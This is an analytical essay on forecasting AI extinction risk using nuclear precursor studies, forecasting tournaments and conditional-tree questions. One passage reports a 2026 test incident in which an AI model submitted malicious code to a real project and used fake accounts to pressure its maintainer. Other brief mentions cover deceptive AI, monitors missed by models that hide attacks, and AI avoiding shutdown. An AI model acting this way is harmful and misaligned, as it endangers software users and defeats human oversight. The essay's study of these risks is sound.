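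Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains why the nuclear industry was in an unusually good position to start assessing accident precursors. The law already required plants to report every failure of a safety function in a standard format. Commission inspectors worked permanently at each plant and could easily notice a missing report, and the penalties for not reporting were severe.

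Minarick and Kukielka (1982) carried out the first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. Of these, 52 had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to severe core damage. They screened a random 10% of the reports again to check for missed precursors, and estimated that they had found about 83% of the precursors in the files.

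### One precursor, step by step

At the 1982 briefing, Minarick took the commissioners through a case from the Calvert Cliffs plant. Its diesel generators, which supply emergency power, had been out of action for 7.5 hours. The plant didn't lose its outside power during that time, so nothing happened. The analysts worked out how likely core damage had been:

1. The plant had to lose outside power while the diesels were down. Plants lost it 0.041 times a year on average, so the chance in 7.5 hours was 0.041 × 7.5/8,760, or about 0.000035.
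2. The plant's own turbine might then have kept it supplied. The analysts gave this a 75% chance of failing.
3. Staff might have got the diesels running in time. The chance of failure was 50%.
4. One cooling pump ran on steam and needed no electricity, but someone had to open its valves by hand. The chance of failure was 10%.

Multiplying the four numbers gives about 1.3 in a million. The full tree also included less direct paths, such as a relief valve sticking open and letting cooling water escape.

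Only the power-cut rate came from counting events. The other three numbers were engineering judgement, so the result was partly a forecast. That forecast will never resolve, because nobody will learn whether staff at Calvert Cliffs would have restarted the diesels that day.

Even when the analysts could count failures, they had to estimate how often the equipment had been needed. Auxiliary feedwater systems, which cool a reactor when the main water supply stops, had failed eight times in 11 years. The analysts counted a failure as 1 if nobody could have fixed it within about 20 minutes, as 0.5 if someone could have fixed it at the equipment, and usually as 0.1 if an operator could have fixed it from the control room. The weighted total was 6.1 failures.

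The analysts then divided 6.1 by the number of times the systems had been called on. Plants reported failed starts but not successful ones, so the analysts assumed monthly tests, added likely shutdowns and start-ups, and estimated the number at about 5,600. The failure rate was 6.1/5,600, or roughly 1 in 900. The Commission's chairman asked whether anyone could confirm the 5,600. Minarick said that would probably take a review of every plant, but he was certain the number was right to within a factor of ten.

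### The first estimate and the industry's objections

The analysts estimated how often American reactors suffered severe core damage by combining the probabilities from individual precursors and dividing by the study's 432 reactor-years. In *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an internal Commission memo, Minogue (1983) reports how the estimate changed after outside review. The table also includes the figure Sattison gives for the second precursor study.

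| Estimate | What it measures | Per 100,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Core melt | 5 |
| First precursor study, 1969–79 | Severe core damage | 170–450 |
| The same, revised after review | Severe core damage | 130–350 |
| Second precursor study, 1980–81 | Severe core damage | 16 |

The first precursor estimate was 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure, but it included severe core damage without melting, while the 1975 figure covered only core melt. The utility Duke Power estimated that this difference accounted for about a factor of ten, which would leave a gap of about three- to ninefold.

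Three events accounted for about 85% of the upper estimate. Three Mile Island counted as one full accident and contributed about half. The other two were a 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama and a 1978 loss of power to many of the instruments at Rancho Seco in California.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, assembled its own team and concluded that the study's estimate was about 30 times too high. It objected that the event trees left out equipment that could have helped, gave operators too little credit for improvising and counted some irrelevant failures. The biggest disagreements concerned those same three events:

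| Event | First study: accidents counted | INPO: accidents counted |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco | 0.25 | 0.00036 |

INPO counted Three Mile Island as about a quarter of an accident by spreading it over about 1,500 reactor-years, including foreign plants and years after 1979. Minogue objected that INPO had not looked for precursors in the added years. This is a serious flaw, because adding reactor-years without searching them for precursors makes the estimated rate look lower. The Commission found that the two sides' estimates differed by a factor of four to seven on comparable calculations.

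For Rancho Seco alone, though, the two teams' estimates differed by a factor of about 700, even though both were reviewing an event that had already happened, in a plant whose design they could look up. The Commission's independent advisory committee on reactor safety expected large differences to remain even if both teams used the same detailed event trees, because so much depended on judgement.

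Some objections led to corrections. Dairyland Power, which ran the La Crosse plant in Wisconsin, complained that the analysts had misunderstood its cooling systems. Oak Ridge agreed and cut the probability for one precursor from 1.8% to 0.012%. Duke Power argued that the study had misjudged five events at its Oconee plant and ignored repairs made since. When INPO made similar criticisms, the Commission replied that the estimate described 1969–79 and was not a prediction. In *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, a Commission memo, Novak expected the changes required after the major incidents to remove about 85% of the risk the study had found.

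The estimated rate fell sharply in the second study. However, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, the report on 1980–81, could not show that all of the underlying decreases were more than chance. Sattison warns against using the programme's reports to infer trends in overall risk, because its selection rules and models kept changing.

American plants have operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another case of severe core damage. At a constant rate of 170 per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a run would be about 0.1%, so either the first estimate was too high or plants became much safer. But the chance is 53% at the second study's rate and 82% at the 1975 rate. This record is therefore weak evidence about which of those two rates is closer to the truth, for the same reason that an uneventful century would hardly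 settle the dispute about AI.

Minogue considered the list of the most dangerous events the most reliable result of the precursor work and the overall frequency the least reliable. Engineers could disagree about a plant's absolute risk and still agree that its backup pumps needed attention.

### What AI near misses could be counted

An AI precursor would be a real case in which a safeguard failed but something else prevented serious harm. Capability thresholds, such as a model matching experts at a dangerous task, are a different kind of warning because they measure what a model could do, not how often safeguards fail.

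A possible near miss occurred in July 2026 during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. An Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

The next step in the nuclear method is to estimate how likely such an attack was to end in catastrophe. Engineers could draw the event tree for Calvert Cliffs because they knew which systems kept the core cool. There is no agreed event tree for AI. One analyst might follow the attack to a power cut, another to a model running beyond its developer's control, and a third might see no path to catastrophe. Sattison argues that a precursor programme needs risk models mature enough to give confidence that they include the possible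 accident sequences. No model of extinction risk from AI meets that standard.

The analyst would also need to know how many times AI agents had a similar opportunity and did nothing wrong. Both attacks and opportunities are easier to count for AI than for a reactor, because researchers can replay a scenario many times. The institute replayed this one, but the original test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), so the attack rate may not apply to ordinary use. AI companies have logs of ordinary use, but there is no public count of how often agents work with comparable access.

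Public databases count AI incidents, but the counts alone can't show how the rate of incidents is changing. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects cases of harm and near harm, largely from news coverage. If its yearly total doubled while the use of AI tripled, the rate of incidents would have fallen by a third. The total could also rise because journalists had become more interested in AI incidents.

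New laws should improve incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

These duties are much narrower than those of nuclear plants. Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers cases where harm has already occurred, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July incident would probably not have qualified, since nobody was hurt and the model did not target its developer.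 A record made up mostly of harmful incidents would also recreate the forecaster's dilemma, because it would leave out most cases where safeguards worked.

Precursor analysis could be more useful for a smaller disaster with a clearer path, such as an AI agent launching a damaging cyberattack on its own initiative. Suppose agents attempt such an attack in one of every million runs, monitoring misses one in ten attempts, and one in 100 of the missed attempts causes serious damage. A billion runs would then produce about one serious attack. Companies could measure the first two rates in tests and check the prediction within months.

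The weak point is that these failures may be linked. A model capable enough to plan an attack may also be good at hiding it, so a monitor that catches 90% of ordinary attempts could miss most of the dangerous ones. Similarly, one fault in a reactor can disable several safety systems at once. Minogue thought such linked failures were an important reason the precursor estimates differed from those of conventional risk studies.

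## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: short-term questions as a test of long-term forecasters

Nuclear engineers count near misses to test a model of how accidents happen, whereas forecasting researchers have mostly tested people. They score forecasters on proxy questions that resolve soon, hoping to learn whose answers to trust on the ultimate question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to find out whether accurate short-term forecasters hold different views about the distant future.

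### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts in past tournaments. The experts studied AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The two groups debated 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating biological catastrophes. The institute counts 172 questions, apparently because many of the 59 asked about several dates.

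Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate. In the last stage, teams could read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and the organizers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive written arguments. For dates after 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, because the outcomes would come too late to score. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

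Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe here means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
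| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at eight times the superforecasters' estimate. The two groups also disagreed about the risk of extinction from any cause (6% for experts, 1% for superforecasters), but they disagreed most about AI.

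Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The format may partly explain this. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled usually waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads.

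The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI extinction is common in that movement. Experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the accuracy study that followed in September 2025.

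Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

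| Question | Superforecasters' probability for what happened | Experts' probability for what happened |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. If the questions were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities would give a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022. Counted as a single observation, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. The correct ratio is somewhere between the two, probably nearer 3 to 1.

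An earlier contest gave a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. The experts may have learned more from the same outcomes.

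On climate technology, both groups in the tournament made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress, the experts by more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

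In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI and less accurate for climate technology. People who study a technology may expect more progress from it, in which case the AI experts did better partly because their field happened to advance quickly.

Over all 38 questions, these differences largely cancelled out, and superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had nearly identical scores. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and that gap could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

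Individual participants failed to beat two simple baseline forecasts, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical participant to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that they beat the trend forecast.

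The institute attributes the baselines' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Neither baseline offers a useful forecast of human extinction, which has no precedent. But most participants had not shown that they could forecast better than a straight line extended from past data, so their short-term record is weaker evidence of their skill as forecasters.

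### Accurate forecasters were no more and no less worried

The institute then compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were close to zero for every risk it examined, and none was statistically significant. When it split the participants into four equal groups by accuracy, the median risk estimates showed no consistent pattern across the groups. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

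Nobody will know the participants' long-term accuracy for decades, so the institute could not test whether short-term skill carries over to long-term questions. It could only measure whether forecasters who were accurate on short-term questions gave higher or lower long-term estimates than inaccurate ones. They did not, so anyone who listened only to the accurate forecasters would still hear roughly the same range of views, even if skill carried over perfectly.

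If skill on short-term questions carried over to long-term ones, one might expect the best forecasters to agree more closely about extinction, since at most one probability can be the best estimate on the evidence they shared. A correlation between accuracy and estimated risk doesn't test this, because it could stay at zero even if high and low estimates both moved towards the middle as accuracy improved.

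Luck could also have hidden a real relationship. With about 120 forecasters, chance alone produces correlations between −0.18 and 0.18 in 95% of samples. The 38 questions, many of them linked, also give only a rough measure of skill. If luck accounts for a share L of the variation in scores, the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by √(1 − L). For example, if the true correlation between skill and estimated risk is 0.3 and three-quarters of the variation in scores is luck, the expected correlation is 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which is too small to distinguish from zero with this many forecasters.

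The long-term estimates may also be noisy. In a separate survey of the public by the institute, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they were asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the topic. But even a much smaller effect would matter when the disagreement is between 0.38% and 3%.

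The narrow range of skill also makes a relationship harder to detect. Nearly all the participants were much better forecasters than the public, and they differed only modestly from one another. Adding less skilled people would widen the range but wouldn't help much with the dispute, because finding that poor forecasters give strange answers about extinction would be no reason to prefer the superforecasters to the experts, or the reverse.

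The two sides often made the same short-term forecasts, a more basic obstacle that more questions and a wider range of forecasters would not remove. The tournament report compared the participants most and least concerned about AI risk on 45 shorter-run indicators and found surprisingly high agreement. People who give the same forecast get the same score. For example, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters' forecasts implied that spending on the largest AI training runs would grow 6% to 11% a year, and experts' forecasts implied 6% to 20%. The research group Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. If Epoch is right, both groups will have been badly wrong, and the result will do little to settle the dispute between them.

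Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people more freely seek evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to get an embarrassing score. The pattern could also arise without this bias, because someone who expects AI to escape human control in 2045 has no reason to forecast anything unusual for 2024. The short-term scores are compatible with both explanations.

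### Would AI questions alone give a different answer?

The correlations in the institute's summary use accuracy over all the resolved questions, so they combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and bioweapons. Accuracy on the AI questions alone might well correlate with higher estimates of AI risk, because the AI experts assigned higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the progress that occurred and were more worried about extinction.

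Such a correlation would be hard to interpret because it would rest on a few questions whose outcomes share a cause, and it would mainly reflect how fast people had expected AI to improve. That expectation is relevant to extinction risk, since AI has to be built before it can kill anyone. But the tournament's follow-up survey suggests that it explains only part of the disagreement about that risk.

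In that survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median rose from 0.225% without the assumption to 1% with it. Among the roughly twenty AI experts who answered, it rose from 2% to 6%. So even if every superforecaster accepted that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median would still be only a sixth of the experts'. The remaining disagreement is about what AGI would do and whether people could stop it, and a score on a mathematics benchmark is very weak evidence about that.

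The superforecasters' errors on AI are therefore a good reason to distrust their forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. The errors also justify raising the superforecasters' extinction estimates somewhat, but they don't show that the experts' 3% is right.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Old forecasts offer a more direct test of whether forecasting skill lasts over long horizons. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the tournament, collected long-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997 alongside a larger study of political experts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last ones resolved in 2022.

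Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of about twenty candidates, nearly all of them countries, would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. They spent roughly a minute on each country. The table averages the results over the three horizons. Lower Brier scores and higher resolution components are better.

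| Topic | Group | Brier score | Resolution component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 0.023 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.097 | 0.033 |
| Borders | Others | 0.092 | 0.038 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the other forecasters. They also beat a baseline that used the true frequency of change over each period, which nobody could have known in advance. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of proliferation, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so their advantage did not come from predicting proliferation everywhere. Specialists in borders and secession had no such advantage.

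Forecasts on both topics became less accurate the further ahead they looked, but accuracy fell about 2.5 times as fast on borders. Specialists had a long-term edge only on the topic where they also had a short-term one. This is mildly encouraging for proxy questions, provided the short-term and long-term questions concern the same subject.

The evidence is thinner than the number of forecasts suggests. Only three countries on the nuclear list changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The questions were also cumulative, so Pakistan's tests counted in favour of 1997 forecasts that predicted them within 5, 10 or 25 years. Some of the specialists' long-term success was therefore their short-term success counted again. Only 15 forecasters were specialists in proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing topics to give long-range forecasting a chance, and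 they warn against sweeping conclusions.

The closest parallel to AI extinction is a question from 1997 about whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Average forecast of nuclear use within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in those 25 years, so the specialists, who had given lower numbers, scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, their average Brier score would have been worse than the other group's, 0.85 against 0.73. The two groups gave almost the same forecasts for 2047 and 2097, so it makes little difference which group one trusts for those dates. The tournament had the same problem, because forecasters who were accurate on short-term questions and those who were inaccurate also gave similar long-term forecasts.

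The forecasters who expected more countries to get nuclear weapons were also no more likely to expect nuclear war. A good record on the spread of nuclear weapons would have been of little help in choosing between forecasts of nuclear war, even though their spread looks like an obvious proxy for their use.

### What the 2030 questions could settle

The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The institute can then check whether the people who did well on the first 38 questions also did well on questions eight years out. This would measure whether skill carries over to longer horizons, which the correlation with estimates of extinction risk does not. A strong relationship would support giving accurate forecasters more weight on eight-year questions, though 2100 is much further away. If there were no relationship, it would be hard to justify using questions that resolve in two or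 three years to decide whom to believe about the end of the century.

The two groups also disagree on some of the AI questions. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports medians of 1% for superforecasters and 9% for AI experts. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. Only five AI experts answered, so their median could have been quite different with a different five.

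Forecasters also estimated when a single AI system would meet four criteria, including reliably passing a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. The superforecasters' median answer was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The median for the nine AI experts who answered was 2046, with a 90% range of 2029 to 2100. If such a system is publicly known by 2030, it will have arrived at least five years before the early end of the superforecasters' range.

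The tournament's direct questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2030 will be almost useless as a test, because humanity's survival to that date would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.0002 to 1.

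## Conditional trees: choosing early questions that bear on AI extinction

The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament got some expert advice on what to ask, but had no measure of how informative each answer would be about extinction risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues then worked backwards from the question of AI extinction. They asked people which early events would change their minds about it, wrote questions about those events, and calculated how informative each answer would be.

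A conditional tree starts with a forecaster's current probability of extinction. It branches on whether an earlier event happens and gives the forecaster's new probability on each branch. Later events can split the branches again.

### From an interview to a question with a deadline

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. The experts were an unusually worried group: 13 of them put the risk of extinction above 10%, while the median expert in the tournament had said 3%. Each interview lasted about an hour and usually went as follows:

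1. The interviewee gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100.
2. They brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely in their own judgement.
3. They picked the best event, or combined several, and added detail.
4. They said what their probability of extinction would be if it happened.
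5. They repeated the exercise for two later dates, following a path of increasingly strong warning signs.

The researchers began with the dates 2030, 2050 and 2070, but people who expected fast progress found those too late, so later interviewees chose their own. Anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions would win a $1,000 prize. Even so, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than likelier, duller ones.

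Institute staff then turned the ideas into 75 questions, a few of which they never finished writing. One interviewee had imagined AI locking large numbers of people out of an important part of life, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question omits the response and asks whether, by 2030, AI systems will have done any of several things in a single country, such as cutting at least 1% of the population off from their savings for a year or stopping at least 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election. Another interviewee suggested "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a concept defined by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. Staff turned this into a question about whether Carlsmith would be at least 90% confident that such a system existed.

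Eight superforecasters, who all put the probability of AI extinction below 1%, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used those quick answers, and colleagues' guesses about what worried experts would say, to choose questions for a longer survey. As a check, they also included two questions picked at random from the bottom half. In the longer survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, and 11 worried experts answered three or six questions each.

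The quick round was a poor filter. It eliminated the question that eventually scored highest, which the researchers added back in a later survey. One of the two random picks came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

### How much an answer is worth

An early question is valuable if the forecaster is unsure of the answer and would change their probability of extinction on learning it. Let U be extinction and C the early event. McCaslin and colleagues define the value of information as

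P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)],

where P(U|C) is the probability of U if C happens, and

D[q, p] = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected improvement in a forecaster's logarithmic score from saying q instead of p, if q is right. The formula averages that improvement over the two possible answers.

No question can be more valuable than U itself, whose value is the entropy of U, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is P(U). Dividing a question's value by this entropy gives its percentage of maximum, which can be compared between forecasters whose initial P(U) differs, such as 0.1% and 20%.

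Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 3%, gives C a 20% chance, and would move to 10% if C happened. The two branches have to average out to the original 3%, so

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × P(U|not C) = 3%,

which makes P(U|not C) 1.25%. The value of information is then 0.2 × 0.0530 + 0.8 × 0.0067 = 0.0160. The entropy at 3% is 0.1347, so learning whether C happens provides about 12% of the maximum.

The Brier score gives a lower figure. The variance of U is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291, and learning the answer to C reduces it by an average of 0.2 × 0.07² + 0.8 × 0.0175² = 0.0012, or about 4%. (The 0.0012 is the resolution component from rain forecasting, for a forecaster who says 10% or 1.25% depending on C.) The logarithmic score gives more credit for raising a small probability several-fold, so by that measure the same answer is about three times as valuable.

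Both measures are defensible. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that Kullback–Leibler divergence matches the value of information to someone making a decision, while the plain distance between the old and new probabilities does not. The institute's percentages still need care, because most would have been smaller if it had used the Brier score.

The calculation also requires consistent answers, which forecasters often failed to give at first. Some implied that C and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone, and the survey prompted them to revise their answers. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a blog post about work done jointly with Rajashree Agrawal, treats such mismatches as informative. In its example, someone starts at 10%, then estimates the probability if a related event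 happens and if it doesn't, and finds that these answers imply 13%. Considering the event has helped them work out what they believe.

### Nine times as informative, from a very low base

The table shows some of the results. The value columns give the average percentage of maximum.

| Event | By | Chance, superforecasters | Value, superforecasters | Value, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% | not asked |
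| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, money or other essentials | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI that has sought power | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading lab's AI behaves deceptively | 2030 | 32% | 0.98% | 0.85% |
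| High AI investment, with poor prospects for safety | 2070 | 38% | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AGI that tests and experts judge to be aligned | 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 14.71% |

("Aligned" means that an AI system reliably pursues the goals its developers intend.)

For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. The highest score, 0.28%, went to the question of whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .10).

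The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because most of its interview questions had already done well in the quick round, whereas the researchers chose the website questions for their popularity. The websites' users also pick questions that interest them, and few are trying to learn about extinction. Unsurprisingly, the result shows that deliberately looking for informative questions works better than taking popular ones.

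The interview questions for 2030 averaged only 1.2% of the maximum, even though that is about nine times the figure for the popular questions. One forecaster raised that average considerably. They gave the question about AI shutting people out of essentials a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which makes the question worth 25% of the maximum for them. Without this answer, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the average for all the 2030 interview questions would fall to about 0.8%, still roughly six times the figure for the popular ones.

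The experts' scores for "no aligned AGI" and "high AI investment" were much higher, but those questions don't resolve until 2070. Their 2030 questions scored an average of 0.63%, compared with 5.9% for the later ones.

The two groups interpreted "no aligned AGI" differently. If it came true, the experts' estimates of the probability of extinction would rise by half on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all.

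All these scores measure what forecasters think would change their minds, not how strongly the events are connected to extinction, which nobody can check. If a forecaster is mistaken about how AI could kill everyone, the questions they rate most highly may be the wrong ones to watch.

The estimates were also unstable. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, seven of the superforecasters took another survey covering all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. On average, they would have become about 11 times as worried if all four events happened and about a third as worried if none did. But two of the seven had meanwhile raised their basic estimates of extinction about fourfold, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. Only two of the 15 questions in the main ratings had a larger average effect than this fourfold increase. McCaslin and colleagues could not say whether news about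 AI or thinking through the scenarios had changed the two forecasters' minds.

The method took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers. Language models might reduce this work. At a small contest during the Manifest 2023 conference, people judged questions without knowing whether a person or a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 had written them. *The promise of conditional forecasting* reports that the judges found the model's questions more informative on average.

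### Twenty-two people look for a deciding question

The institute also looked for questions that would bring opposing sides closer together. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result. The participants were eleven sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) and eleven worried experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

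This time the ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted only if the world economy or population stayed below a very low threshold for at least a million years, so the collapse part of the question would take that long to resolve.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI, not to the discussions. Both sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

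Participants in other adversarial collaborations also often report no clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said their beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run studies together, but the evidence the AI forecasters wanted was years away.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for early questions. Every two weeks, the staff turned about 11 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four of the best eventually received about an hour's thought each. One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would be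 expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 5%, to 21.5.

Individual participants expected to learn somewhat more than that. At least half of each group had a question that was at least 5 to 10% as informative as learning the answer to the ultimate question. At the lower end of that range, a worried participant with a forecast of 25% might have a question with a 20% chance of a yes, which would lower the forecast to 6.2%, while a no would raise it to 29.7%. At the upper end, a sceptic with a forecast of 1% might move to 3.4% or 0.4%, depending on the answer.

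The two groups mostly chose different questions. The worried participants wanted to know how alignment research would turn out. The sceptics cared more about whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies and whether AI would be caught seeking power in harmful ways. A question is informative only to someone who is unsure of the answer. The sceptics put little trust in long theoretical arguments about what goals AI would have, so they would learn a lot from a real demonstration of power-seeking. Many of the worried participants already found those arguments convincing and were less sure whether researchers could solve alignment.

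Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which dominate public discussion, were not strong questions for either side. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried). But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects that change in four centuries can see AI improve quickly until 2030 without becoming much more worried about 2100.

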